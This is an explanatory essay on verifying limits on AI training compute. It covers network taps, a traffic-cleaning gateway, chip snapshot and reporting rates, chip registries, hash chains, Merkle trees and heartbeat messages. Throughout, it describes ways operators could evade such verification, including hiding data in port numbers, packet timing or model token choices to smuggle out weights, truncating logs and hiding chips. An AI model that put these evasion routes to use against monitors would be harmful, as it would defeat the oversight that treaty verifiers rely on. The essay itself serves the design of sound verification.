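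Clocks across the datacenter need to agree because the evidence about one run comes from several places. Perlmutter's counter readings do not include a job number, so Cankur and colleagues matched each reading to a job by comparing its time with the job's recorded start and end. A clock that is ten seconds wrong would misplace about one reading at each end of a job, which is harmless for a run that lasts weeks. The error would matter more if an auditor used matching rises and falls in power to show that two chips were working on the same model. One update of the model's weights may take only a few seconds, so the clocks would have to agree to well within that time.

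An operator could also set its clocks wrong on purpose. The verifier's best protection is to note when each commitment arrives, using its own clock. The arrival time shows that the reading, or a forgery of it, already existed by then, but not when the chip took the reading. If commitments arrive within seconds, as Summit's readings did, the operator has almost no time to forge a more favorable reading.

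### Sending reports live, in batches or by hand

Live sending therefore gives the verifier the strongest evidence, and it needs very little capacity. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, 100,000 chips produce 10,000 hashes a day, or about one every nine seconds. However, the site needs a permanent outside connection, and the timing of messages can reveal something about the operator's work. In the MIRI design, the operator's equipment may hold the hashes and release them in groups or at random times, as long as the verifier can check that the equipment has not changed them.

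Sending commitments in batches suits a site with an unreliable or restricted connection, but it gives the operator more time to tamper with them. If the site sends them once a day and the operator can access them before they are sent, the operator has up to a day to replace any that are incriminating. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya concludes that batches need a storage device that both sides trust, and that both sides should watch the data being retrieved.

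A site with no outside connection, such as a military datacenter, could use Shavit's option of keeping the hashes on the chip. At one 32-byte hash every ten days, each chip would need little more than a kilobyte of memory a year. The nine standard readings are too large to store this way, at about a gigabyte a year, but the chip could store one hash for each day's readings and leave the readings themselves with the host. However, the verifier would learn nothing between visits, and if a chip were destroyed, its record would be lost. An operator could reduce both problems by having someone carry out a list of the hashes every week or month, which inspectors would later compare with the memories of the chips they open.

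Nvidia's monitoring program has an offline mode that writes its readings to files, so someone could carry telemetry out of such a site today. But the operator would control what those files contain.

### Recording the traffic instead

Every method described so far relies on equipment inside or next to the chip. The alternative is to record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. Network taps do this by copying the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On an optical fibre, the simplest tap is a fused-glass splitter that sends part of the light down a second fibre. It has no electronics in which anyone could hide a program, so inspectors can check it with a microscope.

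Naci Cankaya, a MIRI researcher, wrote *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* around this idea. The paper gives its principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". It works like this:

1. The verifier's tap hashes small groups of data packets as they pass. It does not interpret the contents.
2. The hashes leave on a fibre with a splitter, so the operator and verifier receive identical copies. Both note the time of arrival. The tap sends no timestamps of its own, because someone could hide a message in their last digits.
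3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which file or answer.
4. At any later date, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator enters the matching data into a secure facility on its own site, where both sides' computers examine it.

The operator has to commit to all its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, and the verifier can return to old records with better software. Random selection also keeps the work manageable. In the paper's calculation, checking 3,000 random records gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 percent are false, regardless of how many records there are. This assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

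Taps are attractive to rival states because installing them doesn't require the chipmaker's help. Germany's stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because financial rules require such records. But unlike traders at an exchange, a government that owns a datacenter could bypass the taps by running an extra cable, or by sending signals by radio or through the power lines. The MIRI design therefore also needs guards, sensors and inspections. Cankaya asks readers to look for mistakes in the design.

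### The Secure Gateway Device

An operator can still hide messages in the traffic that a tap records. For example, every internet connection has a port number that the sender can choose freely. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit, so 1,000 connections a second would convey about 10 megabytes a day. The order and timing of packets could carry much more.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove these hiding places. It would sit where traffic enters and leaves the datacenter, just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic.

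1. The operator and the verifier each supply a random number and commit to it before either reveals theirs. The device combines the two, so neither side can steer the result.
2. The device overwrites port numbers and similar free choices with these random values, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
3. It holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes any message in their timing.
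4. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

Splitters let each side watch the other's parts of the device, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Nobody has built a system that collects reports from a whole datacenter. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that 100,000 chips answering users at full capacity would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because Python is slow and other researchers have already built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second. Hashing the traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second link would use only about 13 percent of a $4,000 programmable chip. Nobody has tested these components together, especially against a skilled attacker.

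The hardware should be cheap. Cankaya estimates that the parts for tapping the outside connections of a 200,000-chip datacenter would cost $885,000, even if traffic is a hundred times higher than expected. This is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that one such datacenter cost. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

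A larger leak remains in the AI models' answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a verifier who repeats the computation has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding. An operator could use that tolerance to choose words that encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for 200,000 busy chips. At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think repeating the computation exactly could eliminate most of this leak if operators record details such as how many requests each chip processed together.

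### Training runs behind the taps

A tap at the edge of a datacenter is much better suited to checking how people use models than to checking training. Chips in a training run mostly communicate with one another, and that traffic can stay inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent a hidden run, only the removal of its results. This is a serious weakness for enforcing a limit on training, because a developer could keep the finished model in the datacenter and use it there.

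The verifier could put taps around smaller groups of chips, but even a small group can train a large model. A standard Nvidia unit of 256 H100s, running at full speed, would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 45 days. Taps around the unit would record the code and data going in and any saved weights coming out, but not the exchanges between its chips. Google's largest groups contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one.

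Taps on the links between chips would close this gap. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical links would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the datacenter's total cost, and tapping the links to storage another 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The operator could not store all the traffic between chips, so these taps would sample it at random and might have to store the samples themselves. Within a rack, many chips now communicate over copper wire, which a glass splitter can't tap. A copper tap would need the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before anyone could manufacture one.

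Without these inner taps, the verifier has to show that the chips had no spare time for a hidden run, by re-executing the declared work and confirming that it kept them fully busy. This works poorly at a site whose chips are often idle, since an operator could report the declared work accurately and train a hidden model during the time reported as idle.

### Who stores what, and for how long

The two architectures produce very different amounts of data, as the table shows for 100,000 chips. The traffic figures are a deliberate worst case from Cankaya and colleagues, in which every chip answers users at full capacity, each token travels in its own packet, and the device hashes every packet separately.

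| Record | Per day | Per year | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 4-byte readings a second | 311 GB | 114 TB | Operator or verifier |
| Full 80 GB snapshots, one per chip every ten days | 800 TB | 292 PB | Operator |
| Hashes of those snapshots | 320 KB | 117 MB | Verifier |
| Traffic through the outside connections | 3.5 PB | 1,260 PB | Operator |
| Hashes of that traffic | 550 TB | 200 PB | Both |

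The verifier could easily collect all the standard readings if the operator agreed to release them. A year of readings would fit on five large hard drives even without compression. Summit, which collected about half as many values per second, needed 8.5 terabytes a year after compression.

The operator has to store the snapshots because they are large and contain the model, but the verifier could keep their hashes on a memory stick. The site would write an average of 9 gigabytes of snapshots a second. Cankaya and colleagues give a hard drive price of €500 for 28 terabytes, so one copy of a year's snapshots would cost about €5.2 million. That is affordable for a datacenter worth billions, and the actual cost should be lower because weights fill only part of a chip's memory.

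Traffic hashes take up far more space, but recording one hash for every 100 packets would cut them from 200 petabytes a year to 2. Grouping packets this way would also protect the operator's secrets. A single token has only about 200,000 possible values, so if an individually hashed packet holds one token and the rest of it is predictable, the verifier could hash every possibility and look for a match. A group of 100 packets has far too many possible combinations to try.

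Current retention periods vary too much to rely on. Nvidia's monitoring program keeps data on the machine for a day, while Nvidia's *Settings* page lists a default of 365 days for data in its cloud. Nvidia's *UFM Telemetry Documentation* lists 100 days for software that monitors the network between chips. Until May 2026, US federal agencies that met the highest standard of security logging had to keep full copies of their network traffic for only 72 hours.

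For an audit, operators need to keep the data for at least the length of the training run plus the time the verifier takes to inspect it. A three-month run and a 30-day inspection would require about 120 days of storage, or 96 petabytes of full snapshots, so the 100-day default would be too short. Cankaya thinks operators could afford to store users' traffic, training data and some saved weights indefinitely, although privacy law may not allow it everywhere. Longer storage would let a verifier reopen old cases with better tests. It would also leave the operator with a growing archive of pieces of every model it has trained, which would be an attractive target for theft. Operators will therefore probably press for a fixed date after which they may delete the data.

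## Setting how often chips log and report

An audit has three separate timing settings. The snapshot rate is how often a chip records its weights, which Shavit's examples set at 0.1 per day, or once every ten days on average. The reporting interval is how often the operator sends the resulting hashes to the verifier. Shavit says only that the operator does this "periodically". The inspection period is how often inspectors examine a fresh random sample of chips, which is every 30 days in the examples.

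Taking snapshots slows a run down, so Shavit recommends the lowest rate at which a chip from a large run will reliably hold a snapshot. Sending reports takes very few resources, so the reporting interval depends mainly on how fast an operator could complete a forbidden run. The inspection period depends on how many inspectors the verifier can afford and how long after a run it can wait for physical confirmation.

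### Stopping a run or proving it afterwards

A snapshot's hash stays in the chip's permanent memory even after the operator has finished training, moved the model elsewhere and given the chip other work. An inspector who arrives weeks late therefore loses little evidence but can no longer stop the run.

Shavit's design mostly aims at this kind of later proof. Its target is 30 days after the run ends, but this could become about 60 days if the run began partway through an inspection period, because the chips in the first sample would have had less time to log anything.

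Catching a run before it ends is difficult even with instant reports, because a run breaks a size limit of H FLOP only when it passes H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP can't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach 2H, where any snapshot from the second half is evidence of a violation. A government that wants this guarantee for every run of 10^26 FLOP would have to set the legal limit at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

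Requiring approval in advance lets the verifier act much earlier, but only if the report arrives in time. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if a snapshot matches no approved run, the operator has to show that the run is still below the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. If it can't, the verifier has caught a violation, and as much as 99 percent of the computing needed to reach the ban may still remain.

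### How long a threshold run takes

The time an operator needs to reach the limit is

t = H ÷ (N × s × u),

where N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each and u is utilisation. Take 100,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. They reach 10^24 in about 7 hours.

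Newer chips are much faster. Nvidia lists its 2026 datacenter chip, the Rubin, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 for training with 8-bit numbers. Datacenters are growing too. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI site in May 2026 had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation.

| Chips working on one run | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^22 FLOP |
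|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 7.9 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 100,000 Rubins, 16-bit | 7.2 days | 1.7 hours | 1 minute |
| 100,000 Rubins, 8-bit | 40 hours | 24 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Largest site, May 2026 | 3.8 days | 55 minutes | 33 seconds |

Forty percent is high for ordinary work. The 608 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged about 25 percent, which would make every duration in the table 1.6 times as long. A verifier should still plan for 40 percent, because an operator rushing to finish a secret run will tune its code.

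The shortest times, such as 14 seconds, are unrealistic for another reason. The formula assumes that the operator can divide the work perfectly among any number of chips, but each training update needs the result of the one before. If a small run needs 5,000 updates and each takes at least a second, the run lasts at least 83 minutes, however many chips the operator adds. The times in days are much more realistic, since a run that long can fit hundreds of thousands of updates.

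### How short the reporting interval must be

The verifier can stop a run only if the reporting interval plus the time needed to check a report and act on it is shorter than t. The wait for a first snapshot hardly matters on a large cluster, because with 100,000 chips, at least one chip logs about every nine seconds.

With a training limit of 10^26 operations and 100,000 H100s, weekly reports would leave at least three weeks to respond. If the operator replaced the H100s with Rubins and trained in 8-bit, the run could finish before the first weekly report arrived, and daily reports would leave 16 hours to respond. With a limit of 10^24, even hourly reports would leave only about six hours on the H100s and about 45 minutes on the Rubins in 16-bit, which is too little time for an inspector to reach most sites.

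Only an automatic response would be fast enough. In Shavit's online version, each chip sends a hash and then waits for the verifier's confirmation, so the verifier could halt a synchronised run on 100,000 chips within seconds by withholding it. But the verifier could also shut down the operator's whole datacenter this way, which a rival state would be very unlikely to accept.

Chips must report more often if the limit falls or if the cluster gains computing power, whether from more chips or faster ones. A limit ten times lower requires reports ten times as often, as does ten times the computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, an interval that was just short enough when a treaty came into force would be 64 times too long three and a half years later. The limit may also fall. Scher and colleagues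 expect better algorithms to let training runs of a given size produce more capable models over time, and their draft lets the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect.

A treaty should therefore let the reporting interval vary with the operator's computing capacity instead of fixing it in days. For example, it could set the interval at a tenth of the time the operator's registered chips would need to reach the limit, and recalculate it whenever the operator adds chips. Under a 10^24 FLOP limit, an owner of 1,000 H100s would report about every three days and an owner of 100,000 about every 40 minutes.

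Much of the work on verification assumes slower training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of "thousands of AI chips for multiple months". At 40 percent utilisation, 5,000 H100s running for three months perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and weekly or even monthly reports would show such a run in progress. But the largest site of May 2026 could do the same computation in about 14 hours.

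In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and suggests that developers may use more chips instead if that trend ends. An operator that fears detection has a reason to switch to more chips sooner.

A verifier could also gain more time to detect a run by limiting how many chips an operator can put on one job. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes the computing a cloud customer has done over a period, which matters for a training limit, from the capacity available to that customer at a given moment, which matters for a cap on provision. A cap on provision can help enforce a training limit. If no customer could use more than 10,000 H100s at once, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 2.9 days instead of 7 hours, and daily reports would be frequent enough to catch it. The verifier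 would then have to make sure that several customers were not secretly working on one model.

### What snapshots cost

At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a synchronised run on 10,000 chips stops about 1,000 times a day. Each stop probably lasts longer than the 0.6 seconds calculated from Petrie and Aarne's figure for the H100's link speed. That figure appears to combine both directions, but a snapshot travels only one way.

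At half their figure, or 64 gigabytes per second, copying a full 80-gigabyte memory takes 1.25 seconds. A thousand pauses take up 1,250 of the day's 86,400 seconds, or just under 1.5 percent, if they don't overlap. On 100,000 chips the loss is ten times as large, about 14.5 percent, equivalent to switching off 14,500 chips.

For still larger runs, adding up the pauses overstates the lost time because many of them would overlap. On a million chips, the pauses add up to 145 percent of the day, but after accounting for overlap, at least one chip would be frozen about 76 percent of the time. No developer would accept this, so a snapshot that copies the whole memory before training resumes can't work at that size unless the snapshot rate is much lower.

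Most of the delay comes from the link to the host, which is far slower than the chip's own memory. The firmware could instead hash the weights in the chip's memory and let training resume before the copy leaves the chip. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes 15 milliseconds. Sending it to the host would take about 0.64 seconds, assuming that two chips share each 1.8-terabyte-per-second link equally and that half of the link's capacity runs in each direction. For 100,000 Rubins, hashing on the chip would reduce the lost running time from 7.4 percent to 0.17 percent. The lower figure is a best case because it assumes the chip can calculate the hash as fast as it reads the memory. Shavit expects hashing to add little overhead if the firmware can use the chip's own processing power.

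The operator still needs a copy of the weights in case the verifier asks for them, but training overwrites them at the next update. The chip could copy them to spare memory, which lengthens the pause slightly, and send the copy to the host while training continues. The operator would have to leave enough memory free for a second copy of the chip's share of the weights, but engineers usually try to fill the memory with useful work. Repeating the training later to recover the weights would be risky, because even the smallest rounding difference would change the hash.

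Taking fewer snapshots also saves time, and the saving is exactly proportional. Halving the rate halves the number of pauses.

### What the snapshot rate buys

A lower rate makes it more likely that an inspector will open a guilty chip and find nothing. Divide each day into a thousand short slices. A chip that logs f times a day on average has a chance of about f/1000 of logging in any one slice, so the chance that it logs in none of the slices over T days is (1 − f/1000)^(1000T). This is very close to e^(−fT), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the chip holds at least one snapshot is therefore

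1 − e^(−fT).

For f = 0.1 and T = 30, this gives a 95 percent chance. The table shows how the chance falls for shorter runs and how much running time is lost to 1.25-second pauses.

| Snapshots per chip per day | 30-day run | 7-day run | 7-hour run | Time lost on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | 7% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 50% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 25% | 14% |

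Shavit's rate is sensible for month-long runs, since logging ten times as often would raise the share of chips with a record of the run by only five percentage points. At the same rate, 97 percent of the chips used in a prohibited 7-hour run would have no record of it. This matters most at a site that keeps its hashes on the chips, where the verifier sees only the hashes on the chips it samples.

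If every hash goes to the verifier, the total number of snapshots matters more, which averages f times the run's chip-days. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days and leaves about 2,900 snapshots, whether the operator uses 100,000 chips for 7 hours or 1,000 chips for 29 days. Shavit proves a related result for inspections, showing that an operator can't lower its risk of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time.

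The operator can leave fewer snapshots by using faster chips, which need fewer chip-days for the same run. The same 10^24 run on Rubins in 8-bit would leave about 165. A run of 10^22, the size at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft, would leave fewer than two on average. About one such run in five would leave none, so the verifier couldn't find a snapshot of it even by opening every chip in the building.

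The snapshot rate should depend on how much computing a chip can do. To match the snapshots per FLOP of an H100 logging 0.1 a day, a Rubin training in 8-bit would have to log 1.75 a day. At that rate, if each copy took 0.64 seconds, a run on 10,000 Rubins would lose 13 percent of its time. Hashing in memory could reduce the loss to about 0.3 percent, so it becomes close to essential as chips get faster.

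### The nuclear inspectors' timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long had to decide how late is too late. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) starts from "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
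- 1 to 3 weeks for their oxides and other unirradiated compounds
- 1 to 3 months if the material is still inside irradiated fuel
- 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment

These estimates assume that the state already has every facility it needs and has tested the process. The corresponding assumption for AI is that the operator has working code and can use all its chips for one run at high utilisation, as in the calculation of t.

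The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary bases its detection goals on conversion times. Inspectors should detect a sudden diversion within one month for unirradiated material directly usable in a weapon, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or other processing. The IAEA may allow more time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

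The goals only roughly follow the conversion times. Plutonium metal falls under the one-month goal, although a state could turn it into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. The state would still have to move the material and assemble the weapon, which conversion time doesn't include. A verifier of AI training has no such extra time, because the model is ready to use when the run ends.

The IAEA also plans separately for "abrupt" diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb at once, and "protracted" diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. Chip auditors similarly need frequent reports to catch an operator that uses a whole datacenter for a one-day prohibited run, but monthly inspections can still catch one that trains on a few hundred chips for a year.

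The 2001 and 2022 editions list the same conversion times, so inspectors have been able to keep the same timetable for two decades. For chips, Epoch AI projects that one site will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. That site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 hours.

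## Checking that no reports are missing

A verifier can test a forged report by comparing its readings and checking its signature, but it has nothing to test when a report is withheld. If a site has 1,000 chips and the operator passes on reports from only 950, those reports will look ordinary. The verifier will notice that 50 are missing only if it already knows to expect 1,000.

Random snapshots make missing reports harder to detect, because an honest chip may have nothing to report. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5 percent of chips take none in a given 30 days. At a site with 100,000 chips, about 5,000 would therefore have nothing to report even if every chip were honest. To tell these chips from ones with missing reports, the verifier has to know which chips exist, how many entries each one has written, and what it was doing the rest of the time.

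### Building the registry

The list of expected reporters begins at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips fine enough for efficient training, and Shavit suggests watching their key machines by continuous video, much as nuclear inspectors watch fuel production. From there the registry follows each chip to its owner:

1. Inspectors count the wafers, the silicon discs that each hold many chips, as they leave the plant.
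2. Each company that cuts, packages or ships them takes responsibility for what it receives. If any go missing, the latest holder has to answer for them.
3. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the registry links the chip's unique serial number to that owner.
4. The owner reports every resale and every chip it scraps. Inspectors test these entries when they visit chips picked at random.

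If an owner says it has lost or destroyed many chips, the verifier investigates. Shavit would exempt the few datacenter chips that individuals buy.

Shavit expected packaging to be a weak point because more companies package chips than make wafers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is more reassuring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, also dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need, and only three firms make the high-speed memory these chips use. Each model of chip uses a known amount of memory, so inspectors could compare these companies' figures.

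The registry is much harder to keep current after the sale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each of them can divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worked on a study of ways to check where chips are. Of the methods the study reviewed, only on-site inspection and signal timing met all its criteria. Signal timing measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to trusted servers and back, which limits how far away the chip can be. Across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal timing always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

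Signal timing is too coarse to replace a registry, though. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan, which has no start date, to verify locations at smaller cloud companies outside the United States. It cites CSET's figure that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to reveal a chip taken to another country, but not one moved across town to an unregistered building.

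The registry also has to record whether each chip should be reporting yet. Chipmakers generally count a chip as sold when it reaches their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and first use. An "in transit" status would keep new chips from setting off constant false alarms, but it needs an installation deadline so that an operator can't leave chips "in transit" for a year. Even the number of chips a company has installed can be disputed. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), the Guardian used internal documents to put Microsoft's total at about 2.2 million AI chips, but Microsoft disputed the report.

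### The chips nobody has traced

No such registry exists, so a verifier starting today would have to reconstruct one. The best public attempt is an estimate based on sales figures, company disclosures and press reports, with no serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

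Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 percent of the chips to specific facilities, although it was looking only for large sites.

Governments could do much better, since they can order companies to open their sales records. Plan A, a scenario published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China jointly controlling AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in datacenters too large to hide, and customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Unlike Epoch AI's figure, which can be checked against sales, this estimate can't be checked against experience because it is a forecast about an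 agreement that nobody has signed.

The missing 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips would be 303,000 chips, which is still a great deal of computing power. If all of them matched an H100 and ran together at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. The table gives the same calculation for other hidden stocks.

| Hidden chips, at H100 speed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
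|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 16,800 (1.5% of the 1.12 million attributed to China) | 1.7 days | 5.7 months |
| 303,000 (1.5% of all chips) | 2.3 hours | 9.5 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

The third row is closer to the situation Plan A is meant for, because each government would worry about the share of the other's chips that it had failed to find. But that row is based on the optimistic assumption that the hidden chips are a fair sample of the official total. Epoch AI counts smuggled chips separately, and a state that kept half of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips off the registry would have 13 times as many hidden chips as the row includes.

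The AI Futures Project is fairly unconcerned about the remaining 1.5 percent of chips, because it calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage over its rival. That calculation doesn't rule out a ten-day run of 10^26 FLOP, since such a run would not by itself produce a decisive advantage. It is therefore less reassuring for a verifier who must enforce a limit on training runs.

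Hiding 303,000 chips in one place would be very difficult, since they would draw about 300 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal undisguised datacenters above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They conclude that as the limit on training falls, the search for hidden chips fails before any other part of the system. The table supports this conclusion, since a limit of 10^26 can still hold if a few sites of 1,000 chips go undiscovered, but one such site would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 in a month.

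### Chains, trees and counters

Once the verifier knows which chips should report, it has to check that it has received everything each of them logged. The chip can help by numbering its entries and including in each one the hash of the entry before. This is a hash chain. Suppose a chip has logged five snapshots, with hashes shortened here to two characters:

| Entry | Date of snapshot | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
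|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | none | 7c |
| 2 | 9 March | 7c | e1 |
| 3 | 23 March | e1 | 40 |
| 4 | 28 March | 40 | b9 |
| 5 | 11 April | b9 | 2d |

If the operator deletes entry 3, the numbers jump from 2 to 4. Entry 4 also still contains entry 3's hash, 40, which no longer matches anything in the log, since entry 2's hash is e1. The operator can't repair this by editing entry 4, because any edit would change that entry's hash and invalidate the chip's signature on it. Entry 5 would then no longer match entry 4.

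If the operator instead cuts off entries 4 and 5, entries 1 to 3 are still in order and every hash still matches. The remaining log contains no evidence that it was once longer, so an operator with something to hide would much rather cut off the end than delete from the middle.

A counter that can only increase solves this problem. The chip stores the counter in permanent memory, and its hardware prevents the firmware from lowering it. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random value, and the chip signs that value together with the counter and its latest hash. In this example, the chip would sign the number 5 and the hash 2d, so an operator who had handed over only three entries would have to explain the other two. The random value stops the operator from reusing a response that the chip signed on 23 March, when the counter was at 3.

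The same counter also reveals when an operator copies the chip's log after entry 3, does a forbidden run, and then restores the copy, because the next entry will be numbered 6 instead of 4.

Prompt reporting makes the counter less important. If the verifier received the hash 2d on 11 April, the operator can't later pretend that the log ended in March. The counter then only has to protect the entries written since the last report, which is another reason to keep the reporting interval short.

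Checking an entry in a long hash chain is slow, because the verifier may have to work through everything between the entry being checked and the last hash it trusts. Merkle trees make this much faster. The operator hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight records, the operator can prove that record 3 is in the tree by supplying three hashes: those of record 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The verifier combines them with record 3 and checks that the result matches the root it already holds.

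*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) measured the difference on a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree. The tree can also be used to prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, so an operator can't drop old records undetected.

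A site produces few enough snapshot hashes each day that the verifier can collect them all. Merkle trees become useful for telemetry. If each of 100,000 chips records one set of readings per second, the site produces 8.6 billion records a day. Proving that any one of them is in the tree would take 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

Chains and trees cannot reveal a record that the operator never logged. Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording the certificates that identify websites, had the same problem. Its logs are Merkle trees, so nobody can secretly remove a certificate, but a dishonest issuer could avoid logging one. Browsers such as Chrome now reject certificates that come without proof of logging, which makes unlogged certificates nearly useless. Shavit's online design gives chip operators the same incentive to log their records, because it requires a wait for the verifier's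 confirmation.

Certificate Transparency also has to guard against a log operator who shows different people different versions of a log, each of which can be internally consistent. People who rely on the log can detect this by comparing the roots they have received. The members of a treaty body could easily do the same with a few kilobytes of data a day.

### Messages that a chip is still running

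The verifier can use counters to find out how many entries a chip has written, but only if the chip responds. A chip that has stopped responding may be broken, switched off, or still computing after the operator unplugged its network cable. Regular "still running" messages, called heartbeats, at least let the verifier determine when the chip stopped responding.

Each message could contain only the chip's serial number, counter, latest hash and a signature. If 100,000 chips each sent one a minute, the verifier would receive about 1,700 a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could log 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009, so the load is not a serious obstacle.

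The pattern of a silence often suggests its cause:

| Which chips fall silent | Likely honest cause | What the verifier can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| One | A fault in the chip | The repair record and the faulty chip |
| All eight in one server | A crash or maintenance | The server's restart log |
| A whole row | A failed network switch or power supply | Power readings for the row |
| Hundreds in different rows, which return together | Few faults look like this | The job schedule, and an early inspection |

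The chip's counter could also help show how long the chip had power, and so could have been working, during a gap in its reports. Suppose the counter goes up by one every minute the chip has power, as well as at every snapshot. If the chip stops reporting for six hours and returns with its counter 360 higher, it was on the whole time, and the operator must explain the gap to the verifier and provide any snapshots from those hours. If the counter has not moved, the chip was off, unless someone has tampered with it.

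This check does not cover chips that never come back. An operator could report 500 chips as burnt out and move them to a hidden site, so the verifier should require the remains of each chip before removing its serial number from the registry.

Heartbeats also let the verifier interpret a shortage of snapshots across a whole site. In 30 days, 100,000 working chips should take about 300,000 snapshots, and chance alone will rarely shift that total by more than about 1,100. If 1,000 of the chips suppressed all their snapshots, the total would fall short by 3,000, far more than chance would explain. But the shortfall would be the same if those chips had been switched off for the month, so the verifier needs to know how many hours each chip was running to distinguish the two cases.

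### Accounting for every chip-hour

That calls for a set of accounts. A chip that exists for a day has 24 hours to account for, so over any period

capacity = declared work + idle time + faults + unexplained time.

Over two weeks, 100,000 H100s have a capacity of 33.6 million chip-hours. If the operator declares 31 million hours of work, 2.1 million idle and 0.2 million lost to faults, 0.3 million are unexplained. At 40 percent utilisation, those hours would be enough for 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Yet they are just under 1 percent of capacity, a gap that could look like careless record-keeping.

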